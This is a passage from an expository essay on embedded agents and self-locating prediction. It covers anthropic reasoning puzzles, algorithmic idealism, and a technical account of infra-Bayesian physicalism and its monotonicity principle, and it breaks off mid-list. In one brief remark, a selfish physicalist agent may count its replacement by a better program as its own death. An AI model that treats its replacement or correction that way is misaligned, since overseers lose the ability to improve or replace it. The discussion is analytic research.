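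Srednicki and Hartle think this is why science needs $\xi$. In a large enough universe, every theory compatible with our data implies that someone almost certainly has that data. Without an assumption about which observer we are, we can't use the data to tell the theories apart.

Adlam holds that purely self-locating information should never change our beliefs about which world is actual, so for a fixed layout she would leave the odds even. She denies that this endangers science, because most scientific predictions concern how likely a system in one state now is to be in another later. If a random process gave every copy the same 90% chance of a red room, seeing red would be evidence for that process even without $\xi$.

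This approach works well for laboratory experiments but less well for cosmology, and Adlam allows that predictions about constants or global features of a universe may be exceptions. It also treats a case where nine rooms are red by design very differently from one where roughly nine are red by chance, which seems arbitrary to anyone waking up in one of the red rooms.

Letting position count as evidence can also go badly wrong, as in the Doomsday Argument. About 109 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If I treat myself as a random draw from all of them, my place in the birth order had a chance of 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. The shorter future then becomes a thousand times as likely as the longer one.

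Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, objects that the same reasoning penalizes any theory that contains many distinguishable observers, including aliens and people in distant galaxies. He argues that, applied consistently, it leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. In the parable that gives the paper its title, a teacher reasons that we can't be living at the exact center of history. The teacher concludes, with 95% confidence, that the number of people still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it may be zero or many trillions.

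In Lacki's own framework, facts about one's position constrain physical theories only indirectly, by weighting several provisional evaluations of those theories. In a simplified example, a copy finds a scratch on her wall that makes some theory 80% likely if she is in the east wing and 40% likely if she is in the west wing. If she thinks the wings are equally likely, her overall credence in the theory is 60%. When she learns that she is in the east wing, it rises to 80%, because all the weight moves to the east-wing evaluation.

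Lacki argues that the Doomsday Argument fails in this framework when people apply it to themselves, although it can work for an outside observer. This gives the framework an advantage over treating oneself as a random draw from everyone. But until the copy knows which wing she is in, she still needs to assign weights to the two, and Adlam would ask what makes one choice of weights better than another.

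### Starting from the next experience

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) responds to the copies' predicament by treating the observer's next experience as basic and deriving the world from it. Müller begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate it. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the computer. His doctor answers that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the patient's question deserves an answer, because the patient will experience some outcome.

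The theory, which develops the approach of *Law without law*, has two postulates. The first concerns *self states*, the patterns of information that an agent can be at a given moment. The agent's self state alone determines everything there is to say about it at that moment, including what we can infer about its past and future. Under the second postulate, each possible next self state has the chance that a universal method of induction would assign it, given the present one. In Müller's preliminary version, a self state is a finite string of bits, each step adds one bit, and Solomonoff's prior gives the chances. Müller means these as objective chances, which govern what happens whatever the agent believes.

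Before they open their eyes, the ten women share one self state. In Müller's view, each is the pattern that all ten bodies realize, and none is "really" the copy in a particular room. The number of green rooms therefore has no direct effect on what any of them will see. That depends on how easily a program could compute each possible continuation from the present pattern. Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every choice of universal machine, so the theory may give no definite probability for a single glimpse of one of two colors.

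A person's memories contain a huge number of regularities, and the theory predicts by induction that these will continue. Müller concludes that we should expect an ordinary day on Earth however many Boltzmann brains there are.

He also tries to explain why there seems to be an external world. He proves that in the preliminary version, for any computable process $\mu$, an agent has at least a $2^{-K(\mu)}$ chance of having experiences whose probabilities converge to those of $\mu$. This minimum is higher for simpler processes, and the agent can treat such a process as a world it lives in. But $K(\mu)$ must cover both the world's laws and the agent's place in it, so it includes the bits for locating an observer, which Kosoy and Appel wanted to remove.

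Müller's view has some strange consequences. Suppose someone watching a simulation of a woman called Charlie adds a giant pink rabbit next to her house. The figure in the simulation will soon look astonished. But Charlie's self state just before the rabbit appeared is unchanged, and induction from that state predicts an ordinary afternoon. According to Müller, Charlie will probably experience the ordinary afternoon, and the astonished figure will no longer show what happens to her. For similar reasons, he argues that switching off an isolated simulation doesn't end the lives of the people in it.

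No outside observer could check these claims, because they concern experiences that nobody else can record. The preliminary version also can't represent forgetting, and Müller has yet to recover enough of quantum theory. His postulate about induction connects experience with well-understood mathematics, which an arbitrary choice of $\xi$ does not, but it is still an additional assumption about what an observer will see.

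### The kind of observer who measures

Quantum mechanics raises a different problem for a description without observers, called the preferred-basis problem. A particle's spin can be written as a combination of "up" and "down", or equally well of "left" and "right". A measurement produces a definite result from one such set of alternatives, and physicists need to explain which set.

The usual answer relies largely on *decoherence*. When a system interacts with its surroundings, such as air or light, interference between certain states becomes too small to notice, and those states behave like ordinary alternatives. But this explanation requires dividing the world into a measured system, a measuring apparatus and an environment.

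Evans, in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, argues that the physical makeup of a class of embodied agents and the limits on what they can know fix the division between agent and environment. Decoherence explains definite results only relative to the division that comes with these agents' perspective, though the agents don't cause decoherence. People agree about results because they have similar bodies and use instruments in similar ways. Comparing observations is itself an interaction that gives two people a shared context.

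Evans concludes that quantum mechanics is a distinctively human description. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that quantum mechanics properly describes an interaction between two arbitrary systems when no human or human instrument is there to detect it.

This wouldn't help the ten copies. They have the same kind of body, so they would all divide the world in the same way and still not know which color to expect. Evans's argument bears on whether we can have a neutral physical description at all. It also seems circular, because explaining how human bodies fix the division requires a physical description of those bodies. Evans might accept the circularity, since he follows the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in treating the world's structure as emerging from the interaction between agents and the world.

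Quantum mechanics doesn't require this conclusion. Hartle and Hertog use a version derived from Hugh Everett's work, in which the whole universe is a single quantum system and observers are parts of it with no special status.

### Two claims about observers

Someone who rejects privileged observers might mean that no observer is special in the laws of physics, or that prediction and choice need no first-person element. Writers on this question disagree about both claims.

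| | Is every observer ordinary as far as the laws are concerned? | Can prediction and choice do without a first-person element? |
|---|---|---|
| Srednicki and Hartle | Yes | No, if our data may have copies |
| Adlam | Yes, since the physical facts single nobody out | Mostly; choice among copies also depends on whom the agent cares about |
| Lacki | Yes; the physical hypotheses are third-person | No; one's position weights the evaluations |
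| Müller | No; the basic law governs observers' states, though it favors no individual | No |
| Evans | No; quantum mechanics belongs to a kind of agent | No |

The ten copies are consistent with the claim about the laws, because Srednicki and Hartle can add $\xi$ to a theory without changing the theory itself. But they are a problem for the claim about prediction, because anyone who thinks a copy should expect green has to add something to the physical description, whether $\xi$, a principle of indifference or a law about experience. Adlam avoids this only by denying that there is anything the copy ought to expect.

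The example doesn't support the agent-environment split either, because a distribution over copies doesn't require fixed channels or a protected policy. A Cartesian agent also faces the same problem. Each of its bridge rules picks out one body, so if ten bodies fit its observations equally well, it has ten hypotheses with different bridge rules, and the prior weights it gives them do the same job as $\xi$.

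The gap in the third-person description is also fairly narrow, because it exists only when at least two observers have exactly the same data. An agent whose data occurs once can describe that data, find where it occurs and predict what happens there next. Even exact copies may not matter much for choosing what to do, because an agent that cares about the whole outcome can compare outcomes without knowing which copy it is. It does need to know which parts of the outcome depend on its decision.

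## How can an agent act on a description that does not mention it?

Suppose a thermostat's program has a complete list of the particles in its room and the laws they follow, but nothing in the list is labeled "thermostat". The program still has to work out which parts of the future depend on its decision, because otherwise it has no basis for choosing.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent can act on a description that does not mention it by using its own source code. The agent compares what the world would be like if its program output "on" with what it would be like if the program output "off". If the two worlds differ physically, something in the world is running the program, and the agent controls the differences. A *realized computation* is one whose result the physical world depends on in this way.

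The comparison is odd because a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the value of 7 × 9, so at most one of the two worlds is mathematically possible. The theory therefore requires beliefs about mathematics as well as physics, and those beliefs have to allow for outputs that the program doesn't give.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

*Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty represented by a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a simple rule, but the agent has no idea what produces the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian might treat the odd-numbered bits as fair coin flips. If two-thirds of them are 0, none of the Bayesian's hypotheses is true. Kosoy explained to Filan that this can also stop the Bayesian from learning the rule for the even-numbered bits.

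An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that all follow the same rule for the even bits and together cover every way the odd bits might behave. The agent judges each policy by its highest expected loss across the set, where loss is the opposite of reward. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than this worst case. This guarantee requires the agent to plan as if an adversary had picked the distribution.

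An embedded agent can hold a set of partial descriptions of its world, one of which is true, even though it can't hold a full description.

### Computations and physical states

Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ the set of outputs they can give. A *computational universe* assigns an output to every program, and the set of all computational universes is

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

Most members of $\Gamma$ are mathematically false. In one of them, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 42. Each computational universe also assigns outputs to programs that never finish, which does no harm because no physical event could contradict those outputs.

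The other ingredient is a finite set $\Phi$ of physical states, each covering the whole history of the world. Every hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis can be about particles and another about quantum fields. Neither has to include actions or observations.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint beliefs over $\Gamma\times\Phi$. The beliefs are joint because mathematics and physics are connected. For example, someone who runs a program on a laptop without knowing its output still expects the number on the screen to match that output.

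Each member of the set $\Theta$ is a *contribution*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. Contributions are needed because the next step deletes some of the probability. $\Theta$ contains all mixtures of its members and every contribution smaller than one of its members. At least one member has a total of exactly 1.

### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* turns a belief about mathematics and physics into a belief about which computations are realized. It adds a third variable, $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If a program has the same output in every universe in $\alpha$, the physical facts determine that output, and the program is realized. If each possible output occurs in some universe in $\alpha$, nothing physical depends on the program.

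The transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is a set of contributions over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a physical state. A contribution $\theta$ belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

- $\theta(y,\alpha,x) > 0$ only if $y\in\alpha$.
- For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, the contribution $\theta_s$ belongs to $\Theta$, where

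$$\theta_s(y',x) = \sum_{\substack{(y,\alpha)\,:\; s(y)=y',\; y'\in\alpha}} \theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

The first condition means that the physical facts never rule out the true mathematics. The second tests independence. If physics leaves a mathematical question open, we can change the answer without changing our beliefs about physics. The function $s$ replaces each computational universe with another. If the replacement is still in $\alpha$, it is compatible with all the physical facts, so the probability moves there. Otherwise it contradicts a physical fact, and we delete that probability. The original hypothesis must allow what remains.

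Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a display that may or may not be connected to it. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, and its hypothesis gives these probabilities for the display:

| | Display shows 0 | Display shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Program outputs 0** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Program outputs 1** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To find how likely it can be that the universe isn't running the program, suppose the output is 0. We split the first row into a realized part, where $\alpha=\{0\}$, and an unrealized part, where $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. Let $s$ change the output to 1. This deletes the realized part, because 1 isn't in $\{0\}$. The unrealized part survives and must now fit within the second row.

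So in each column, the unrealized part can be no larger than the smaller of the two rows' numbers. That limit is 0.2 in the first column, where the display shows 0, and 0.1 in the second, where it shows 1. The highest possible total is therefore 0.3.

Kosoy and Appel prove the general rule for a program with two outputs. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which here is

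$$\tfrac12\bigl(|0.9-0.2|+|0.1-0.8|\bigr) = 0.7$$

The highest probability that the program is unrealized is 1 minus this distance. This maximum would be 1 if the two rows were identical. If they had no overlap, it would be 0, and the universe would certainly be running the program.

A loose wire would produce these numbers. With probability 0.7 the wire makes contact and the display shows the program's output. With probability 0.3 it doesn't, and the display shows 0 two times out of three. As in the table, the chance of a 0 is then 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and 0.2 if it outputs 1. But a display that always receives the output and sometimes garbles it could produce the same table, and then the universe would always be running the program. So 0.3 is only an upper limit on the probability that the universe isn't running the program.

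### Why a single distribution isn't enough

The construction fails with ordinary Bayesian beliefs. Suppose the display ignores the program completely, and a Bayesian gives each output a probability of 0.5. The program should count as unrealized, which requires that changing every output to 0 gives another belief that the hypothesis allows. But the new belief gives output 0 a probability of 1, and the hypothesis allows only the Bayesian's one distribution, which gives it 0.5. In fact, the universe runs the program in every member of the transform whose probabilities add up to 1.

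The test also fails for a Bayesian who is certain of the program's output. Changing the output always produces a belief that the hypothesis excludes, so the universe always counts as running the program. The test works only if the agent treats other outputs as possible, and Knightian uncertainty lets it do so without assigning them particular probabilities.

A Bayesian agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions also makes bad choices, because an action looks better the less likely the agent is to take it. To evaluate "off", the agent keeps only the contributions that give no probability to any other action. If it is 90% sure of choosing "on", each remaining contribution has a total probability of at most 0.1, so every loss that follows from "off" shrinks to a tenth of its size. If it were certain of choosing "on", no probability would be left, and "off" would have a loss of zero.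 An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior has a contribution with a total probability of 1 for each action, so the losses don't shrink.

### From realized programs to a choice

The agent's program $G$ takes a history and returns an action, so each history $h$ gives a separate computation $G(h)$. If a universe runs $G$ on the history "the reading is 19", then the agent exists in that universe and sees 19. This test serves as a bridge rule, and the agent applies it to every hypothesis with the same source code.

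The agent also needs a loss function. The loss can't be defined directly on physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of them, $\Phi$. Translating each $\Phi$ into the things the agent cares about would require another bridge rule, which would bring back the problems Kosoy and Appel wanted to solve. They instead make the loss depend on which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. A selfish agent cares about the histories on which the universe runs the agent's program. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which it can define a paperclip, and it wants the universe to run the computations that make up a world with many paperclips.

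This commits the agent to a controversial view about value. Kosoy accepted in her conversation with Filan that a physicalist agent can't prefer real paperclips to simulated ones. Its loss function also can't distinguish a quantum universe that contains a simulation of classical physics from a classical universe that contains a simulation of quantum physics. Some people would welcome this, since it spares them from worrying about whether they live in a simulation. But the theory can't express the preference of someone who wants a real garden and not a simulated one.

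To compare policies, the agent gives each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ an ordinary prior weight $\zeta_i$, and applies the bridge transform to each one separately. It discards the physical states, which it no longer needs, and mixes the results into a single set $B$. The loss of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\theta\in B,\;\mathrm{supp}\,\theta\subseteq C^\pi}\;\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

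Here $C^\pi$ is the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which the agent's program behaves as $\pi$ requires, and $\mathrm{supp}\,\theta\subseteq C^\pi$ means that $\theta$ assigns zero probability to all other pairs. The maximum is the worst case. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest $L(\pi)$.

For example, suppose a thermostat's hypothesis doesn't specify whether a window is open. If the thermostat's program outputs "on", the chance that the universe next runs the program on a reading of 20 is between 0.6 and 0.9. If it outputs "off", the chance is between 0.1 and 0.3. The loss is 0 if the universe runs the program on a reading of 20 and 1 if it doesn't. The worst-case expected loss is 0.4 for "on" and 0.9 for "off", so the thermostat chooses "on".

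Hypotheses in which the universe never runs the program usually have no effect on the choice, because their loss is the same for every policy. Similarly, the action the policy gives for a reading of 19 matters only under hypotheses in which the universe runs the program on that reading. So the agent can choose a complete policy in advance, without having to update its beliefs as readings come in.

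### Which copies the agent answers for

The simplest definition of $C^\pi$ would require the program to follow $\pi$ on every history. Then the agent would also be responsible for copies of itself with false memories. For example, someone could run the thermostat's program on an invented log, in which it had switched the heater off all night, to see what it would do next. An agent that had to allow for such copies could never rely on its own records, so it couldn't learn.

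Kosoy and Appel therefore count only real histories, in which the universe ran the program at every earlier point and the program produced the recorded actions. On any other history, the agent treats its program's output as an event outside its control. The required continuity is logical, so a program that someone switches off for a year and then restarts from the same point still has a real history. The agent can also use a computer for experiments, and a history counts only if that computer has produced correct results.

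This rule is sensible, but there is little justification for it. Kosoy and Appel called it tentative when they published it. They had one result in its favor, that $C^\pi$ depends only on what the policy does on histories that could arise under that policy.

In the puzzle about the ten copied women, the theory gives no probability of seeing red, so the women would have to decide what to do without one. If one copy sees red and nine see green, the universe runs the same program on "red" and on "green", and the theory does not count how many copies see each color. Kosoy argued to Filan that counting copies makes no sense for programs. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how to count one computer that performs every step twice to catch errors, or one with unusually thick wires.

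### Recovering the ordinary picture

If the world divides into an agent and an environment, a more general theory should give the same answers as the usual theory. Kosoy and Appel prove that theirs does, under certain conditions.

A Cartesian hypothesis $W$ gives the probabilities of complete sequences of actions and observations for each policy. $W$ may also be a set of such environments with no weights assigned to them. In the translation, the only programs are the agent's own responses to each history, so a computational universe is just a policy. The physical states are the complete sequences. The translated hypothesis combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with the probabilities in $W$.

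After the bridge transform, the universe runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur. For a selfish agent, the loss of every policy is also the same as in the original theory:

$$L(\pi) = W(\pi;\,L_0)$$

where $L_0$ is the original loss function and $W(\pi;L_0)$ is the worst expected loss of $\pi$ over the environments in $W$. A thermostat in a room that fits the loop of actions and observations would therefore lose nothing by reasoning as a physicalist.

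The theorem doesn't cover an environment that responds to what the agent would have done in another situation. For example, a predictor might decide whether to pay an agent by simulating it in circumstances that never arise outside the simulation. A selfish physicalist counts the simulated experience as its own, but that experience isn't part of the agent's history under the original hypothesis, so the two losses can differ. A second version of the theorem allows the agent to use a general-purpose computer if the other programs it can run are unconnected to its behavior. If the agent simulates itself, it should expect to experience the simulation.

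### Why nothing can be worse than nothing

The theory's most counterintuitive feature is the *monotonicity principle*. Other things being equal, a physicalist agent's loss cannot increase when the universe runs more computations. The worst outcome is a universe that runs none of the computations the agent cares about.

The principle holds because the bridge transform gives only an upper limit on the chance that a program is unrealized. A description of the display might leave out the circuits behind it, where some other program might be running. Any description could be a coarse summary of a more detailed one, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never certain that one isn't. Suppose the agent would like a particular program not to run. It plans for the worst case, which is always that the program runs, whatever the agent does, so this preference can't affect its choices.

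Consider a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. Its losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red only})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green only})\ge L(\text{both})$$

This holds even if the red room is a torture chamber. Death is the worst outcome for such an agent, and another copy of itself can never make the outcome worse. An agent that cares about other people must regard the destruction of everyone as at least as bad as any amount of suffering.

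Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents takes the loss of the best-off copy, assuming the worst possible continuation if that copy's life ends early. Suppose each of the ten women, before opening her eyes, can buy a ticket that pays $1 if her room is red. If they buy at 99 cents, the best-off copy gains one cent. If they refuse, nobody gains anything. So a physicalist with this loss function would buy at any price below $1, although nine of the ten copies lose what they paid. Other monotonic loss functions would give different answers, and Kosoy and Appel call this one somewhat arbitrary.

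They offered several responses. The one they found most plausible is that people aren't perfect physicalists, so a theory of human preferences might have to describe Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. They also considered that something might be wrong with the formalism, or that an agent can never be sure death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death might be a belief about what follows it. As a last resort, one could accept the principle.

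The idea about death seems strained. Many people believe that some lives are worse than no life, and they don't appear to be making a prediction about an afterlife. Treating humans as imperfect physicalists is more reasonable, but then the theory doesn't describe the people whose values an AI system would be supposed to serve.

Kosoy and Appel suggested that the practical damage might still be small. An AI with a monotonic version of its user's preferences would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, and count only the good ones. They noted that this could happen if an AI served several users, since a world built to please one user might contain atrocities against another.

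### Removing the principle

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren (2025) presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The main change is a *conservative bridge transform*. It keeps only the contributions to the original transform in which physics leaves as many computational questions open as possible, then adds whatever else is needed to make the result a consistent hypothesis. In effect, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the agent's hypothesis contains a reason why the program must be running.

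In the display example, the original transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.3 that the program is unrealized. Under the conservative transform, that probability is exactly 0.3 for every contribution with a total of 1. This lets an agent believe that a program probably isn't running, so it can prefer that outcome and act on that preference. Ogren also points out that a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

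The revised theory keeps some sensible properties. For example, if a program has two possible outputs, and its output determines whether a second program runs, then the universe must also be running the first program.

The drawback is that learning more can now introduce a possibility that the agent had ruled out. Ogren gives an example with one program, two possible outputs and only one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running, because the physical state is the same either way. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, its hypothesis excludes the other output, so under the conservative transform it concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

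Under the original transform this can't happen, because a narrower hypothesis always has a narrower transform. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning, since an agent can find out that a program is running but can't confidently find out that it isn't. But the revision is an improvement for describing human preferences, because an occasional surprise when beliefs narrow is easier to accept than the claim that no world could be worse than an empty one.

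### Is there a fact about which programs the universe runs?

In Ogren's example, the program started running when the agent became certain of its output, although nothing else in the world had changed. This suggests that realization depends on the agent's knowledge. The original theory has the same feature, because any mathematical fact assumed in a hypothesis automatically counts as physically settled. A theory designed to avoid privileging any observer would then depend on what one observer knows.

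Kosoy and Appel replied that the agent is part of the physical world. When it learns a mathematical fact, its memory contains that fact, so the physical world depends on that fact. A second agent who knew that the first was a rational physicalist would have to agree. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree more generally, because their hypotheses don't start from different points of view, but she hasn't proved this.

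The reply covers facts that someone has learned, but not the probabilities attached to outputs that a program never gives. If the program in the display example outputs 0, nobody will observe what the display would have shown after a 1. Another hypothesis could match the first on everything that actually happens but give both rows the same numbers, in which case the program might not be running at all. Direct observation of this program can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

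Indirect evidence can help. If the same display has followed the outputs of a hundred other programs, the simplest hypothesis is that it follows this one too. Engineers reason this way when they say that a fuse would have blown if the current had been higher. So claims about realization are probably about as objective as other claims about what would have happened. That is objective enough for a thermostat and a display, but it may not be enough for an agent whose entire loss function depends on which computations are running.

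The definition is also very broad. By Ogren's account, someone who arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid has realized the calculation 7 × 9, because a different answer would require a different arrangement. Realization requires only that something physical depends on the answer, whether or not anything in the world works through the steps.

### What the theory drops and what it keeps

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the split from the description of the world, but not from the description of the agent.

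| | Standard loop | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| **What a hypothesis is about** | Percepts, given the agent's actions | Computations and physical states |
| **Bridge rule** | Part of every hypothesis | None; the agent looks for its own source code |
| **Boundary in the physical world** | Fixed in advance | None |
| **The agent's existence** | Given | Depends on the hypothesis |
| **Possible actions and observations** | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance |
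| **The agent's program** | Safe from the environment | Known to the agent; the universe may stop running it |

These changes solve some of AIXI's problems with damage. If an anvil destroys the computer, the universe stops running $G$, and a hypothesis can predict this. If a magnet forces the heater off, a hypothesis can include that the temperature no longer depends on $G$'s output. But the agent still identifies itself with one program. If someone replaces that program with a better one, a selfish agent may count the replacement as its own death.

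The agent also has to know its own source code. A computer program can easily get access to its own text through a standard technique called quining. But this requirement excludes AIXI, which has no finite source code. Kosoy and Appel instead define how intelligent a given program is. They take the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline would do at least as well as the program, and express it in bits. A program that only one random policy in 1,024 would match or beat scores 10.

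People don't know their own source code, but Kosoy doesn't regard this as a serious problem. A person who wants to use the theory to decide what to do can follow a procedure that has access to its own text. Someone who wants to use the theory to describe an agent needs to know that agent's code, but the agent itself doesn't need to know it.

The fixed sets of actions and observations are harder to dismiss. Someone must decide what counts as an input or an output before writing $G$ as a function from histories to actions. The theory doesn't require locating those inputs and outputs in the physical world, which is progress. But we can't use it to find an agent in an unfamiliar physical system, because we need the agent's program before we can apply the theory.

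It is also unclear how well a physicalist agent would learn. Ogren calls the missing theory of learning the biggest remaining hole. Kosoy expects at least a simple guarantee that if an experiment that risks little would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The guarantees researchers hope to prove would need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, which an embedded agent can't take for granted.

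Experiments have so far tested only the underlying decision theory, not whether an agent can find itself in a physical description. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret (how far it fell short of the best it could have done) was lower than that of standard agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets the payoffs based on what it expects the agent to do. These results support worst-case reasoning when a standard agent's hypotheses are all false.

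A physicalist hypothesis can also include the agent's influence without explaining it. In the toy model in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, for instance, the agent consists of a policy and a memory tape, and the modeller specifies how the universe depends on that policy. The bridge transform can find the agent's program only because the modeller has already included it in the model.

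## What do toy models leave out when they postulate the agent's influence?

A toy world might contain only a lamp, which is on (1) or off (0), and an agent that chooses the lamp's next state at every step. We can write the laws of this world in two ways.

Version A uses the agent's policy $\pi$ directly:

$$\text{lamp}_{t+1} = \pi(\text{lamp}_t)$$

The agent can follow one of four policies. "Keep" leaves the lamp as it is, "flip" reverses it, and the other two turn it on or off regardless of its current state. This law has *policy-dependent dynamics*, meaning that the agent's policy is one of its parameters.

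Version B has a second cell, $w$, which contains 0 or 1, and one fixed law for both cells:

$$\text{lamp}_{t+1} = \text{lamp}_t \oplus w_t \qquad\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. So the lamp never changes if $w$ is 0 and flips at every step if $w$ is 1. The agent's policy is now a fact about the starting state.

A lamp that follows "keep" in version A behaves exactly like a lamp with $w=0$ in version B. But version B raises questions that version A lets us skip: which policies physics permits, what makes one part of the world the controller, and how the controller came to be there.

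In version B, physics permits only "keep" and "flip". No starting state makes the lamp follow "always off", because that policy sends both lamp states to off, and the law of version B never merges two states into one. A world with such a reversible law could still contain a lamp that always turns off, but the lamp's old state would have to move somewhere else, such as a blank cell, and the world would need a supply of blank cells. Version A includes "always off" without this requirement.

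It is also less obvious than it looks that $w$ is the controller. We can describe the same world by the lamp and a different quantity, $u = \text{lamp}\oplus w$. The law then becomes

$$\text{lamp}_{t+1} = u_t \qquad\qquad u_{t+1} = \text{lamp}_t$$

so the two quantities simply trade values at every step, and neither looks more like an agent than the other. Nothing physical has changed. In version A nobody can raise this problem, because the policy isn't a part of the world at all.

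Finally, nothing in version B explains the value of $w$, which has never changed. A larger world might contain a factory that makes controllers and sets their switches, and then the law and an earlier state would explain why this lamp flips. Version A cannot represent such a factory, or an accident that breaks a controller.

### A quantum agent with a memory tape

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a model that is related to version A but much richer. In this model, an agent with a memory tape acts on a quantum environment. Each cell of the tape is either blank or holds one observation and one action.

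Each action has a *unitary* map, a reversible change of the environment's quantum state that preserves total probability. For each policy $\pi$, the model defines an operator $U_\pi$ that advances the whole universe by one step. The operator compares the environment with a fixed list of possible observations, writes on the tape the observation and the action that $\pi$ gives for the observations so far, and applies that action's map to the environment. The state after $T$ steps is $U_\pi^T$ applied to the starting state.

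If the environment begins in a combination of states that would give different observations, the universe ends up in a combination of tapes, each with its own record and action, and nothing selects one of them.

Writing on the tape is reversible too. The model adds the new entry to whatever the cell already holds, wrapping around like an odometer, so the old contents can be recovered. The policies are all deterministic, so to model an agent that tosses a coin, we put the coin in the environment.

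The tape is physical, but the policy isn't stored anywhere. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 2,046 strings of observations that the agent might have to respond to, and so $2^{2046}$ policies. Storing any one of them would take up to 2,046 bits of memory, while the tape holds ten observation-action pairs, or about 20 bits. So the part of the agent that the model leaves out of the universe could be a hundred times as large as the part it includes.

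### Does the toy agent see ordinary quantum mechanics?

The model tests whether infra-Bayesian physicalism gives sensible answers about quantum mechanics. It compares the theory with the *Copenhagen interpretation*, in which the universe's state collapses after each observation to the part that matches what the agent saw. The Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities, gives the chance of each result.

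The physicalist agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, which the post describes as a representation of free will. For each policy, the agent uses the Born rule to assign probabilities to the results of every possible measurement on the universe, but assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are related. The bridge transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which of its responses the universe runs, and therefore about which observations copies of the agent have made.

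The probability that no copy of the agent makes an observation does not always equal the Copenhagen probability that the agent does not make it, as a small example shows. The environment is a qubit, a system with two distinguishable states, and the agent is equally likely to observe 0 or 1. There is only one step, and neither of the two actions changes the qubit. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that the agent does not observe 1 is 1/2.

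If reading the tape were the only possible measurement on the universe, the physicalist answer would also be 1/2. But the laws also allow measurements on the qubit and the tape together. One of these gives a particular result with probability 2/3 under the agent's policy, and never gives that result under either of the policies that would respond differently to a 1. So the probability that nothing physical depends on the agent's response to a 1 is at most 1/3.

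The claim that there is only one copy of the agent fails in the same example. With another measurement, there is at least a 1/2 probability that both copies exist, one that saw 0 and one that saw 1. The theory is therefore a kind of many-worlds interpretation, but it assigns probabilities to which worlds exist. Oddly, a copy may be more likely to exist up to some moment than to have any continuation after it, as if a branch of the universe had disappeared.

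A looser agreement with the Copenhagen probabilities does hold. The highest probability of an observation going unrealized lies between two limits that depend only on its Copenhagen probability. Both limits are close to 1 for very unlikely observations and close to 0 for nearly certain ones. For example, probably nobody observes a run of a thousand quantum coin tosses that all land heads. This agreement is enough for the agent's statistical tests to come out much as a physicist would expect.

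A policy's loss can also differ between the two interpretations, because the physicalist loss function counts the best-off copy and there may be more than one. If the first observation traps the agent in a good or a bad situation forever, its average loss will always differ between the two. But if the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, and each observation fully determines the state of the environment, then the best achievable loss per step becomes the same under both interpretations as the time horizon grows, and a policy that is best under one is nearly best under the other.

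These results are a success for the theory, which could easily have produced nonsense. They use the original bridge transform, so they would need rechecking under Ogren's revision. They also take the universe's dependence on the policy as given.

### What would replace the postulate

The post lists three simplifications: the model explicitly divides the universe into agent and environment, its only mathematical facts are the agent's own responses, and it assumes that the policy influences how the universe evolves. A more realistic model would start from a non-Cartesian description and derive the agent's influence from a theory of origin, which explains how the agent comes to exist.

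The post sketches how this might go.

1. Choose a large set of programs that includes calculations in physics. One program might compute the eleventh decimal digit of some quantity in a quantum field theory and check whether it equals 7.
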